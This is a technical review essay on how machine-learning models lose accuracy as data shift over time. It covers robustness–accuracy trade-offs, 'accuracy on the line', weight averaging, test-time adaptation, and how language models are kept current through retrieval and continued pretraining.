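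For example, each of 10,000 weak features could have a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Their average then has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign in 99.9% of cases. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses the sign of each mean, so the average has the wrong sign in 99.9% of cases.

Every classifier for this task faces a trade-off:

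1. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy must get at least four fifths of these right, so in such cases it has to follow the weak features and ignore the strong one.
2. After the attack, a case in which the strong feature is right has the same mix of evidence, with the strong feature pointing one way and the weak ones the other.
3. The classifier follows the weak features again, so it gets at least four fifths of these cases wrong. Its accuracy under attack is at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%.

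A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. It loses almost 5 points on ordinary data, and more training data would not recover them.

Change over time is usually gentler than an attack. Hairstyles go out of fashion, but they rarely all reverse their meaning at once. Tsipras and colleagues did not study this case, but their example extends to it. Suppose some of the 10,000 weak features turn into pure noise, while one classifier keeps using every feature in the way that was best for the original data:

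| Change in the weak features | Accuracy using all features (%) | Accuracy using the strong feature only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 95 |
| Half become noise | 97 | 95 |
| All become noise | 67 | 95 |
| All reverse | 0.6 | 95 |

The classifier that uses all the features remains more accurate until almost 60% of the weak features have become noise. An owner who expects to retrain before then has no reason to give up the 5 points of accuracy.

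*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) similarly argues for relying on features that cause the answer, because these stay predictive when deployment conditions change. Like the invariance penalties described earlier, this approach gives up the accuracy that unstable features provide today.

### Losses that come from too little data

Robust training can reduce accuracy on the original data even when some model is perfect on both the original and the altered data. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how adding a correct example can make a model worse. For example, suppose the right answer always equals feature A and feature B is irrelevant, but both features are zero throughout the training data. Ordinary training picks the smallest weights that fit, so it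 gives both features a weight of 0. If we add one correct example in which A, B and the answer are all 1, the smallest weights that fit become 0.5 for each feature.

The error in A's weight has fallen from 1 to 0.5, while the error in B's weight has risen from 0 to 0.5. If A has a variance of 1 in real use and B has a variance of 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75 (0.25 from A and 2.5 from B). Enough further examples would bring the weights to 1 and 0 and remove the problem.

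Raghunathan and colleagues then tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At each step, this method finds the slight change to each image that raises the loss most, then trains on the changed image. To reduce the cost, they used robust self-training, which has two steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled images and use it to give pseudo-labels to 500,000 unlabelled ones.
2. Run adversarial training on both sets together.

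| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The unlabelled images recovered 4.5 of the 7.9 points of accuracy that adversarial training had lost. But they also improved ordinary training, so the gap between the two methods narrowed only from 7.9 points to 4.6. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training eliminates the loss in accuracy, assuming unlimited unlabelled data.

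Training against rotations and small displacements did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which went from 94.6% to 95.0%. Accuracy on the worst rotation or displacement rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. A network presumably loses little by ignoring the exact angle of a ship, whereas the fine texture that an attacker can alter often helps it classify the image.

The two groups saw opposite effects of adding data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled set grew. Theoretical work by Min and colleagues in 2020 may reconcile these results. They found that when models are trained against weak attacks, the drop first grows with more data and then disappears, but with strong attacks it remains however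 much data there is.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the trade-off is not inherent for images. In the standard image datasets it examines, examples of different classes are well separated, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust. The paper attributes the failure to find such a classifier to current training methods. The argument doesn't apply to lending, where two applicants with identical files can have different outcomes.

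### From attacks to natural change

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and correct answers that an attacker can overturn. Its training method, TRADES, reduces the second kind of error but increases the first. In Raghunathan and colleagues' tests, ordinary training had 4.8% ordinary mistakes and 94.4% overturned answers, while TRADES had 16.0% and 28.6%. An owner whose model faces no attackers would lose 11.2 points of accuracy in exchange for protection that may never be needed.

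There is little sign that the protection also helps with natural change, which might still have made it worthwhile. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models, including some with adversarial training. Robustness to artificial changes, such as attacks and added noise, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Results were generally poor, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

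The adversarial results are most likely to apply to malware detection, because attackers study detectors and change the features that expose their malware. As expected, the T-stability detector described earlier scored worse than plain Drebin for four years and better afterwards.

### Steadier models that are still less accurate

Holzinger and Colletti looked for a similar trade-off in models that had no special training for robustness. They filled in a drift matrix for each model and averaged its scores over all the training dates. They compared 21 networks on the Yearbook portraits. Twelve were trained only on the portraits. The other nine were large frozen encoders pretrained on other images, with only a final linear layer trained on the portraits.

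The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of the model's advantage over guessing (50%) that remained in later years.

| Network | Own period (%) | Later years (%) | Decay (points) | Advantage kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 68 |
| Large multilayer perceptron | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 65 |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 69 |
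| Smallest multilayer perceptron | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 63 |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50 |

A multilayer perceptron is a plain network with no built-in assumptions about images. The paper's text gives 62.3% as the smallest one's starting accuracy, but its results table lists that figure as the average for later years. Adding the decay to that average gives a starting accuracy of about 69.4%.

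Although this perceptron decayed the least, its low accuracy in later years makes it a poor choice for an owner who wants to retrain less often. If the owner allowed at most 30% error, it would need replacing on its first day. Its low decay is also due in large part to its low starting accuracy, since a model that begins near 50% has little accuracy to lose. It aged slightly faster than the convolutional network when measured by the advantage it kept. DINOv3-S, the encoder with the lowest decay, lost half of its advantage.

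Holzinger and Colletti attribute the decay to the features each design tends to learn. Convolutional networks learn sharp local details, such as the area around the eyes, which separate the classes well in one period but change soonest. This explanation is plausible, but size also matters. The two larger perceptrons had no built-in assumptions about images either, and they decayed by more than 12 points, about as much as the smallest convolutional network. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that their comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of design from that of size.

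The averages also combine very different results from different training dates. Networks trained only on portraits from 1905 did no better than guessing on later portraits. One convolutional network trained through 1944 fell from 98.8% to 81.4% accuracy. Most networks trained through 1978 scored higher on later portraits than on portraits from 1978. At all three later training dates that the paper reports in detail, the smallest perceptron was among the three worst networks on future portraits.

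Frozen encoders generally decayed less than convolutional networks, by 7.9 to 10.4 points, but none matched even the smallest convolutional network in later years. The portraits were only 32 by 32 pixels, which may have put encoders built for larger pictures at a disadvantage.

The task was to predict an Amazon review's star rating from its text, using reviews from 2014 to 2023. The error below is the mean squared error in stars, calculated separately for each rating and then averaged, so that rare low ratings count as much as common high ones.

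| Model | Own period | Later periods | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Small recurrent network | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Network that ignores word order | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa-v3, frozen | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language encoder, was the steadiest model, but its average error on later reviews was still higher than that of the first three. The less accurate models did overtake in one case. When trained only on the first half of 2014, recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, did slightly better on reviews from that period than networks that ignore word order, but their average error on later reviews was higher, at 1.10 against 0.99. With training data up to 2017 or later, the recurrent networks were ahead again. An early lead seems least reliable when a model is trained on a short period and then used for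 years.

The third task, sorting scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, showed no trade-off. The networks trained for the task had an average AUC of between 97% and 98% on data from their training period and lost about 3 points on later data, whatever their design. The two least accurate encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and ELECTRA, lost the most, at 6.5 and 7.3 points. DeBERTa-v3 had been the steadiest model on reviews but was the second least steady on preprints, so an encoder's steadiness can depend on the task.

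Pretraining also makes the two text tasks easier than real deployment. The trained networks took their word representations from a frozen RoBERTa model from 2019, so a network "trained through 2008" had indirect access to later vocabulary. This breaks the rule from malware research that everything used in training must be older than the test data.

*Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a similar pattern for models that combine several kinds of input. As the inputs got worse, many of the more accurate models lost accuracy faster, but they generally remained more accurate than the others.

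### Accuracy on the line

In many tests, the models that are most accurate on the original data are also the most accurate after a shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks, and measured each model's accuracy on the original data and on new data. They converted both accuracies with the probit function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, and plotted them against each other. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line.

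Accuracy on CIFAR-10 explained 99.5% of the variation in converted accuracy on its reproduction, CIFAR-10.1. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, accuracy on the original distribution explained 98.4%. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training length or amount of original data moved it along the line relating the two accuracies, but not off it. In language, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats this correlation as so routine that it removes the effect before comparing test sets.

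A line also makes it possible to tell whether a method adds robustness or just accuracy. Effective robustness is

accuracy on new data − accuracy that the line predicts from the model's original accuracy

Holzinger and Colletti did not calculate effective robustness, but their Yearbook averages fit a line well. A line drawn through 50% on both axes and through the large convolutional network predicts the later accuracy of 19 of the other 20 networks to within 1.5 points. For the smallest perceptron, it predicts 61.1%, and the actual accuracy was 62.3%. The exception is ConvNeXt-S, which scored 2.8 points above its prediction. The differences in decay therefore follow almost entirely from differences in starting accuracy, and network design added very little effective robustness.

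Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation for such lines. In their mathematical model, each class is a round cloud of points, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves them in a random direction. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the direction that any given classifier relies on. The shift therefore affects all linear classifiers in nearly the same way, through the rescaling, which produces a line. The result doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses the direction to target the classifier.

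For an owner whose data shift in this way, the most accurate model today is also the best one to leave in service, so robustness doesn't require giving up accuracy on the original distribution. This also fits the Wild-Time results, in which robustness methods rarely beat ordinary training.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. Among models that detect tumours in tissue images, those that scored about 95% on images from the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital.

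In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on the same tissue images from different random starting points and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions that did better on the original hospitals did worse on the new one. The pattern disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten networks together, each after ten passes, as earlier studies had done.

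They found inverse relationships on four of five further datasets. One of the four was the Wild-Time set of preprint titles, where the shift is over time. Accuracy on the original years and accuracy on later years peaked at different stages of training. Holzinger and Colletti saw no trade-off on preprints, perhaps partly because they used AUC, which is unaffected by how common each subject is. A model gains accuracy by matching the old class frequencies, but this can lower its accuracy when the frequencies change.

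Teney and colleagues suggest that the relationship between accuracy on old and new data depends on the size of the shift. Under a small shift, most useful features stay useful, and the two accuracies rise together. Under a larger shift, more features become misleading, and the relationship weakens or reverses. Under an extreme shift, every model does badly. They call this ordering informal, and it can't be used to predict which case a particular shift will be. A model's owner can get some guidance by holding back the newest year of labelled data and choosing between versions of the model by their accuracy on that year.

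*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can also reverse the relationship when the training data contain many irrelevant features. A model can use these features to memorise the wrong labels, which may do little harm until the features shift.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question whether the usual tests can reveal a trade-off at all. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that a test of reliance on misleading features has to change those features enough to do harm, and that a test set which does so should not show accuracy on the line. In the 2026 version, they audit the leading test sets and find that most still show it. They recommend looking for natural upheavals, such as a pandemic. This is a good objection to using those test sets to dismiss invariance methods. It matters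 less to an owner whose own data change as the satellite images did, because the model still has to cope with shifts that leave misleading features alone.

An average can also hide a trade-off. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for parts of a new dataset on which models that were more accurate on the original data were less accurate. They compared 1,800 models that sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Over all 71,433 images from a new source, the correlation between original and new accuracy was 0.86, but on a selected 55,000 of them it was −0.60. The models with higher original accuracy did worse on several groups of patients, including those with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs.

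The search picks images because they produce a negative correlation, so it was likely to find some. But the researchers checked the selection on models not used in the search, and the same number of randomly chosen images showed a strong positive correlation. The size of the selection also varied greatly. In a set of drawings and sketches, the relationship was clearly negative for only about 6% of the images.

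An owner who wants the fewest total mistakes would still choose the model with the best original accuracy, because it also does best on the new X-rays overall. That choice could be wrong if patients like those in the selected part became more common, much as in the two-group example.

### Checking the line without labels

*Agreement-on-the-Line* offers a way to test for a line using only unlabelled inputs. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, so does agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. The two lines nearly coincide. An owner could therefore proceed as follows:

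1. Train several networks on the original data.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on held-out original inputs and on new ones.
3. If the converted figures fall on a line, use that line to estimate each network's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the original data.

Across eight datasets, agreement followed a line closely where accuracy did, and only there. The estimates are less reliable when misleading features change. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the line then bends into a moon shape and that agreement lies above accuracy, so an owner would overestimate the model's accuracy. Like every method that uses only unlabelled inputs, this one cannot detect a pure concept shift.

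### Pretraining and averaged weights

Pretraining sometimes makes a model more accurate on shifted data than its accuracy on the original distribution would predict. In Miller and colleagues' tests on satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned were more accurate on both old and new images, but the relationship between the two accuracies was the same as for networks trained from scratch. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the relationship was different. ImageNet shows animals from many viewpoints, which may have helped with cameras at new angles, whereas satellite images are always taken from directly overhead.

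Andreassen and colleagues found in 2021 that pretrained models gain accuracy but lose effective robustness as they are fine-tuned. A model that was never trained on the owner's data has no bias towards the quirks of that data, but it is usually less accurate on it.

Later in 2021, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT, which combines the two models by averaging their weights:

final weights = (1 − c) × pretrained weights + c × fine-tuned weights

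The combined model is the pretrained model at c = 0 and the fine-tuned model at c = 1. For a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of features, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores. Suppose a positive score means the right answer. On a photograph like those in the owner's data, the fine-tuned model scores 3 and the pretrained model scores −1. On an unfamiliar sketch, the fine-tuned model scores −1 and the pretrained model scores 2. With c = 0.5, the averages are 1 and 0.5, so the combined model gets both right. Deep networks are not weighted sums, and averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a model that performs badly. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and stays fairly close to them.

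Wortsman and colleagues applied their method, WiSE-FT, to CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on images and captions from the web. WiSE-FT was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five shifted versions of ImageNet, and it raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. The final model is a single network, so predictions take no more compute than before.

Accuracy does not always improve on both the original and the new data. Wortsman and colleagues extended the idea in 2022 to averages of many fine-tuned models, which they called model soups. Ramé and colleagues averaged models that had first learned different tasks. Teney and colleagues point out that some of Ramé and colleagues' results form bell-shaped curves, in which accuracy on new data rises with accuracy on the original data up to a point and then falls. Past that point, a model's owner has to choose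 between higher accuracy on the original data and higher accuracy on the new data.

Trying WiSE-FT still takes less compute than trying most other methods. The owner can calculate the average for several values of c in minutes and measure each resulting model's accuracy on the original data. It is harder to know how much longer the model could go between retrainings, because tests on sketches and new collections of photographs don't show how its accuracy would change over time.

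### When the original data return

Test-time adaptation can also lower accuracy on the original distribution, but the loss appears later, for example when fog clears and the model is again given images like those it was trained on. Recalculating normalisation statistics makes no lasting change to the model, although it slightly lowered accuracy on almost clean images in Guha Majumdar and Saha's tests.

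Tent's scales and shifts, by contrast, remain adjusted to the fog. The 2022 paper that introduced EATA measured the effect by adapting networks to corrupted images and then testing them on clean ones. Tent lost accuracy on the clean images, while EATA's penalty on changes to important weights preserved almost all of the original accuracy. ROID similarly pulls the model back toward its original weights, by mixing them in with WiSE-FT's formula after every update.

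Testing the model on the fixed set of labelled cases suggested earlier would reveal this loss. The owner can also keep a copy of the original weights and switch back when the input statistics return to their training values.

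## Language models: old training text and new facts

Training a large language model from scratch costs far more than refitting a loan classifier, so its owner has more to gain from delaying retraining. A model trained on a broad range of text may cope with much of the change in the style, vocabulary and topics of the text it receives. But it also becomes outdated as new facts arise after training ends. For example, the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election, even though the question stays the same. This is a concept shift, and robustness cannot supply a name that was not in the training data.

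### How web text drifts

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how language models go stale. They took three large collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. Every model saw about 8.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then tested each model on pages from every year in its collection. If L(s, t) is the loss on year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

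L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This is staleness measured in loss, and it can also be calculated for a model tested on text older than its training data.

The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test pages, so the models didn't suddenly fail at any age. It grew faster when the test pages were newer than the training pages, as they always are for a deployed model, than when they were older. One likely reason is that a page from 2020 can discuss 2015, but not the other way round.

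Some of this drift comes from how the pages were collected. All three collections draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that widened its coverage in 2017. The number of different websites then doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Text that looks machine-written also became more common after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Users' questions did not necessarily change in the same ways.

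In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated a model with 3 billion parameters every month and compared each version with a model trained on all the months up to July 2024. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. With their best all-round method, perplexity was about 2% higher than the comparison model's on pages from the month just learned. On later pages, up to eleven years newer, the gap averaged 17%. It was 10% for news sites and 6% for Wikipedia pages, so the web as a whole drifted more than either.

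New facts explain only part of the gap. In a separate test on names in Wikipedia, perplexity on later versions was 7.6% higher for changed passages and 5.5% higher for unchanged ones. The comparison model may have seen the unchanged facts more often.

### Scores that move for other reasons

Thomas and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, on material from different years, without web access. In one test, the models had to identify the papers missing from citations in scientific articles from 2012 to 2025, and both did worse on later articles. In another, they answered questions about news from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on later news.

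Neither trend shows that the models were out of date, because there is no newer model for comparison. The news questions stop in 2020, years before these models appeared, and the web probably covers later news more fully than earlier news. The citation test offers every paper cited in the article as a possible answer, so it gets harder if reference lists grow.

Old test scores can still mislead an owner deciding whether to retrain. Across 19 open models and 12 dated tests, last year's score predicted the next year's with an average error of 2.0 percentage points, while the average of all earlier years was off by 3.1 points. On a set of programming problems compared monthly, the previous month's score was off by 8.5 points and the average of all earlier months by 15.5. On the preprint titles from Wild-Time, the average of past scores ranked the same Llama model first in all 11 years predicted,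 but a Qwen model was best in 10 of them.

### Guessing the next weights

If a model's weights moved steadily from month to month, its owner could work out next month's weights without any new data. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested this idea. Write θ_t for the weights after training on period t. They tried three ways of estimating better weights for the future:

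- Averaging: θ = Σ α_i θ_i over past periods i, where the α_i are not negative and add up to 1.
- Shrinking: θ = α θ_t, with α between 0 and 1.
- Extrapolating: θ = θ_t + α (θ_t − θ_(t−Δ))/Δ, where Δ is the time between two saved versions and α sets how far to continue the trend.

Suppose one weight was 1.0 last month and is 1.2 now. Averaging the two equally gives 1.1, shrinking the current weight by 4% gives about 1.15, and extrapolating one month ahead gives 1.4.

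Madaan and colleagues used news articles from 2012 to 2016, split by month, and four of the Wild-Time datasets. On the news articles, they trained T5 language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters to predict text and write summaries. Each period's training started from the previous period's weights. This matters because two networks trained separately can behave alike but have very different weights, in which case the difference between their weights can't be used to infer what changed over time. They chose α using only past data, as a model's owner would have to.

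On news summaries, a model trained once, in January 2012, had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than one updated every month, so there was plenty of room for improvement. But none of the three methods consistently beat the latest weights. The table gives average accuracy on later years, in per cent.

| Method | Yearbook | Headlines | Preprint titles | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
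| Latest weights | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Shrinking | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Averaging | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Extrapolating | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary training on all past data | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.4 | 67.6 | 40.6 | 30.8 |

Shrinking matches the latest weights here because the best α was 1, which means no shrinking. It helped a little on the news. In a test on summaries two years ahead, it lowered perplexity in the second year from 7.66 to 7.59.

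Extrapolation did badly even when Madaan and colleagues chose α using future data. The best α was often well below a full step and sometimes negative, which meant moving back towards the older weights. Averaging had worked for WiSE-FT, which mixed in a broadly pretrained model, but here it mixes in models fitted to older periods.

The latest weights come from training on each new period's data. Frequent retraining was therefore the method that performed best, so the result does not give an owner a reason to leave the model unchanged.

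### Looking new facts up

Retrieval supplies new facts through the model's input instead of its weights. A search system finds documents related to the question and adds their text to the input, and the model answers from that text. The owner has to keep the documents current, which is much cheaper than training. Retrieval therefore changes the input, X. "Who is the prime minister?" has a new right answer after an election, but the same question with this morning's newspaper attached is a new input, and a model that reads well can answer it without retraining.

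Without retrieval, a language model is less accurate on events after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. Daily Oracle, a test that Dai, Teehan and Ren introduced in 2025, turns each day's news into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reproduces some of its results. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 68% before its cutoff to 53% after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 74% to 61%. Dai and colleagues found that the decline continued even when models could retrieve articles. But Daily Oracle is a forecasting test, so the retrieved articles may not contain the answer.

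Search helps far more when the answer is already on the web. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tests models on facts that go out of date, such as a company's quarterly revenue or whether a person is still alive. Search raised the models' accuracy at checking claims about such facts by 27 to 42 percentage points. This gain is much larger than any in this section from changing the weights, although the tests differ.

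The models did not always use what they found. On sports questions, 20% of answers based only on the short extracts in the search results were out of date (53 of 262), compared with 2% (1 of 48) when the model opened a page and cited it. The models may have opened pages on easier questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that an owner should make the model read the pages.

Retrieval also works better when the model has already learned about the subject. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that giving small language models a passage with the answer roughly doubled their accuracy. Even with the passage, every model did better on questions whose answers were also in its training data. Those questions may be about better-known subjects, which would make them easier anyway.

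A model that answers from memory without searching gets no help from retrieval, and it may favour the old answer. In 2025 Vietnam reorganised its administrative units, which changed many addresses. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests 16 models on units whose change they had already learned about. When the prompt gave no date, 12 of the models gave only the old unit in 89% to 100% of their answers. The other four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, did so in 6% to 70% of their answers, and in 0% to 38% when the prompt stated a date after the reform.

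A more recent training cutoff doesn't guarantee more recent answers, because there can be more old text than new text about a subject for years. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) finds that the OLMo 2 models, whose training data end around 2023, sometimes gave answers that had been right only in earlier years when asked about 18 facts that change regularly.

### Learning from users' questions

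Test-time adaptation needs a different loss for language models. When Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, applied Tent's entropy minimisation to them, it usually made them much worse. Their own method, TLM, trains the model to predict the user's question instead of making it more confident in its answer. For a question x of T tokens, it lowers the perplexity

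P(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)))

TLM handles each question as follows:

1. Compute the question's perplexity under the original model.
2. Skip the question if its perplexity is below about 20, since the model already predicts such text well.
3. Otherwise, take a training step on the question, giving more weight to questions with higher perplexity.
4. Apply the change to a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and leave the original weights alone.

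Becoming better at predicting questions could improve the answers because the same weights produce both. If a small step of size η makes question x more likely, the log-probability of the right answer y changes by approximately

η × ∇log P(x) · ∇log P(y | x)

The answer becomes more likely when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues found that the dot product of the gradients was not negative in 98.75% of 400 batches. As with test-time training on images, a model's owner can't check the directions of the gradients during use.

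The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, scored by ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording between the model's answer and a reference answer. In the offline version, the model adapts to the whole set of questions before answering any of them. In the online version, it answers as it goes and updates its weights after every 100 questions.

| Subject | Original model | TLM, offline | TLM, online | Tent, offline |
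|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 | 0.078 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.007 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 | 0.011 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 | 0.037 |

Hu and colleagues' headline figure of at least 20% comes from the offline version, and it doesn't hold for every model, since Llama 2 13B improved by 16% in finance. A live service would have to use something like the online version, whose gains in medicine and finance were only 5% to 6%.

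Part of the gain may come from style, since ROUGE gives an answer a higher score for using the same words as the reference. Madaan and colleagues criticise a closely related score for this reason. But TLM also helped on school mathematics problems with exact answers. The offline version raised the score of one Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 78% to 91% and that of Llama 3 8B from 76% to 81%, while two other models gained less than a percentage point.

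None of these tests covers events after the training cutoff, and TLM probably wouldn't help with them. The question "Who won yesterday's election?" does not contain the winner's name, so a model can learn to predict the question perfectly without learning the answer. TLM adapts a model to unfamiliar vocabulary and phrasing. The model also trained on only 5,000 questions per subject, which is too few to show whether it would stay stable over months of use.

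### Updating a model instead of starting again

Continued pretraining trains an existing model on new text. This is still retraining, but it takes much less computing than starting from scratch. Li and colleagues tested it on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on another 330 billion divided equally among the other 113. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, one for about every two years of releases, using 1.16 trillion tokens in total. Updating the existing model therefore took 62% less computing.

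A model updated only on new text gradually forgot the old text. Li and colleagues reduced this forgetting by drawing half of each month's tokens from earlier months (replay) and by lowering the peak learning rate over the years so that later updates changed the weights less.

The table shows how much higher or lower each approach's perplexity was, in per cent, than that of a single model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower numbers are better. The test text comes from about the same time as the newest training data, except in the second row, where the models are retrained every two years and the test text can be up to two years newer.

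| Test text | Updated on new text only | Updated with replay and falling learning rate | Retrained every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, current month | −1.1 | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Web pages, earlier months | +8.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Stack Overflow answers | +4.6 | +7.7 | +5.8 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.2 | +7.3 | +5.9 |
| Mathematics answers | +3.0 | −1.9 | −2.8 |
| NumPy documentation | +7.3 | +4.0 | +0.8 |

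On web pages in general, the updated model with replay was better than the retrained ones on current text and practically equal on old text. On particular subjects, the results were mixed. Replay hurt performance on questions from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library that first appeared in 2016. Most of the older crawls contain little or nothing useful about PyTorch. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a library that dates from 1995, where the older crawls were more useful, though on NumPy retraining from scratch was still clearly better than any kind of updating. The best share of old text therefore depends on what the model will be used for.

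The 62% saving also depends on comparing the updates with training all seven models from scratch. The last of those models used 220 billion tokens, half as many as the whole series of updates. An owner who trained only two models from scratch, one in 2013 and another in 2024, would have used 330 billion tokens, less than the 440 billion used for updating, but would have run an increasingly outdated model for eleven years. Continued pretraining therefore keeps a model current with fewer tokens than repeated retraining, but uses more than waiting to retrain once.

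### Do updates teach new facts?

Perplexity doesn't show whether a model can answer questions about recent events. Öncel and colleagues tested that ability in six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 6 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after its cutoff. For the OLMo 2 models, that was about 0.15% of the tokens used in the original training. They then gave each model questions from Daily Oracle.

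They report F1 averaged over the possible answers, which I convert here to a scale of 0 to 100.

 

Five of the six models improved on questions about events after the cutoff, and the average gain was 4.3 points. OLMo 2 7B gained 9 points, while the smallest Llama model lost 1. Models originally trained on more text per parameter generally gained less, but Llama 3.1 8B was an exception, and six models are too few to establish the pattern.

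The updates reduced general ability only a little. Average accuracy on 13 standard tests stayed within 1 point of the original for every model. The clearest loss was on a test of common sense, where OLMo 2 7B fell from 64% to 58%. Training on more text hardly helped. A broader set of 40 billion tokens gave the same scores as the 6-billion-token set for two of the three models compared, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training.

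Many answers also changed for the worse, which average scores don't show. Across 191 versions of the models, for every 10 answers that went from wrong to right after the update, about 6 went from right to wrong. Some of these changes probably came from guessing rather than learning or forgetting, because several models started with close to 50% accuracy on the true-or-false questions. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For OLMo 2 7B, the counts of changed answers imply that accuracy on older true-or-false questions rose by 16.7 points, but the accuracy table shows a rise of about 7 points.

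Öncel and colleagues then updated Llama 3.2 3B three times, each time with six months of text. The table gives its F1 after each update and after a single update on all 18 months.

| Questions about | Original | First update (early 2024) | Second update (late 2024) | Third update (early 2025) | Single update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Early 2024 | 48.2 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
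| Late 2024 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 54.5 | 55.4 |
| Early 2025 | 50.7 | 56.6 | 57.6 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

Three small updates worked about as well as one large one, and the model did not lose its older knowledge. But the bottom row makes it unclear what the updates taught the model. The first update raised the score on questions about early 2025 by 5.9 points, out of an eventual 8.2, even though it used only text from early 2024, written before the events in those questions had happened.

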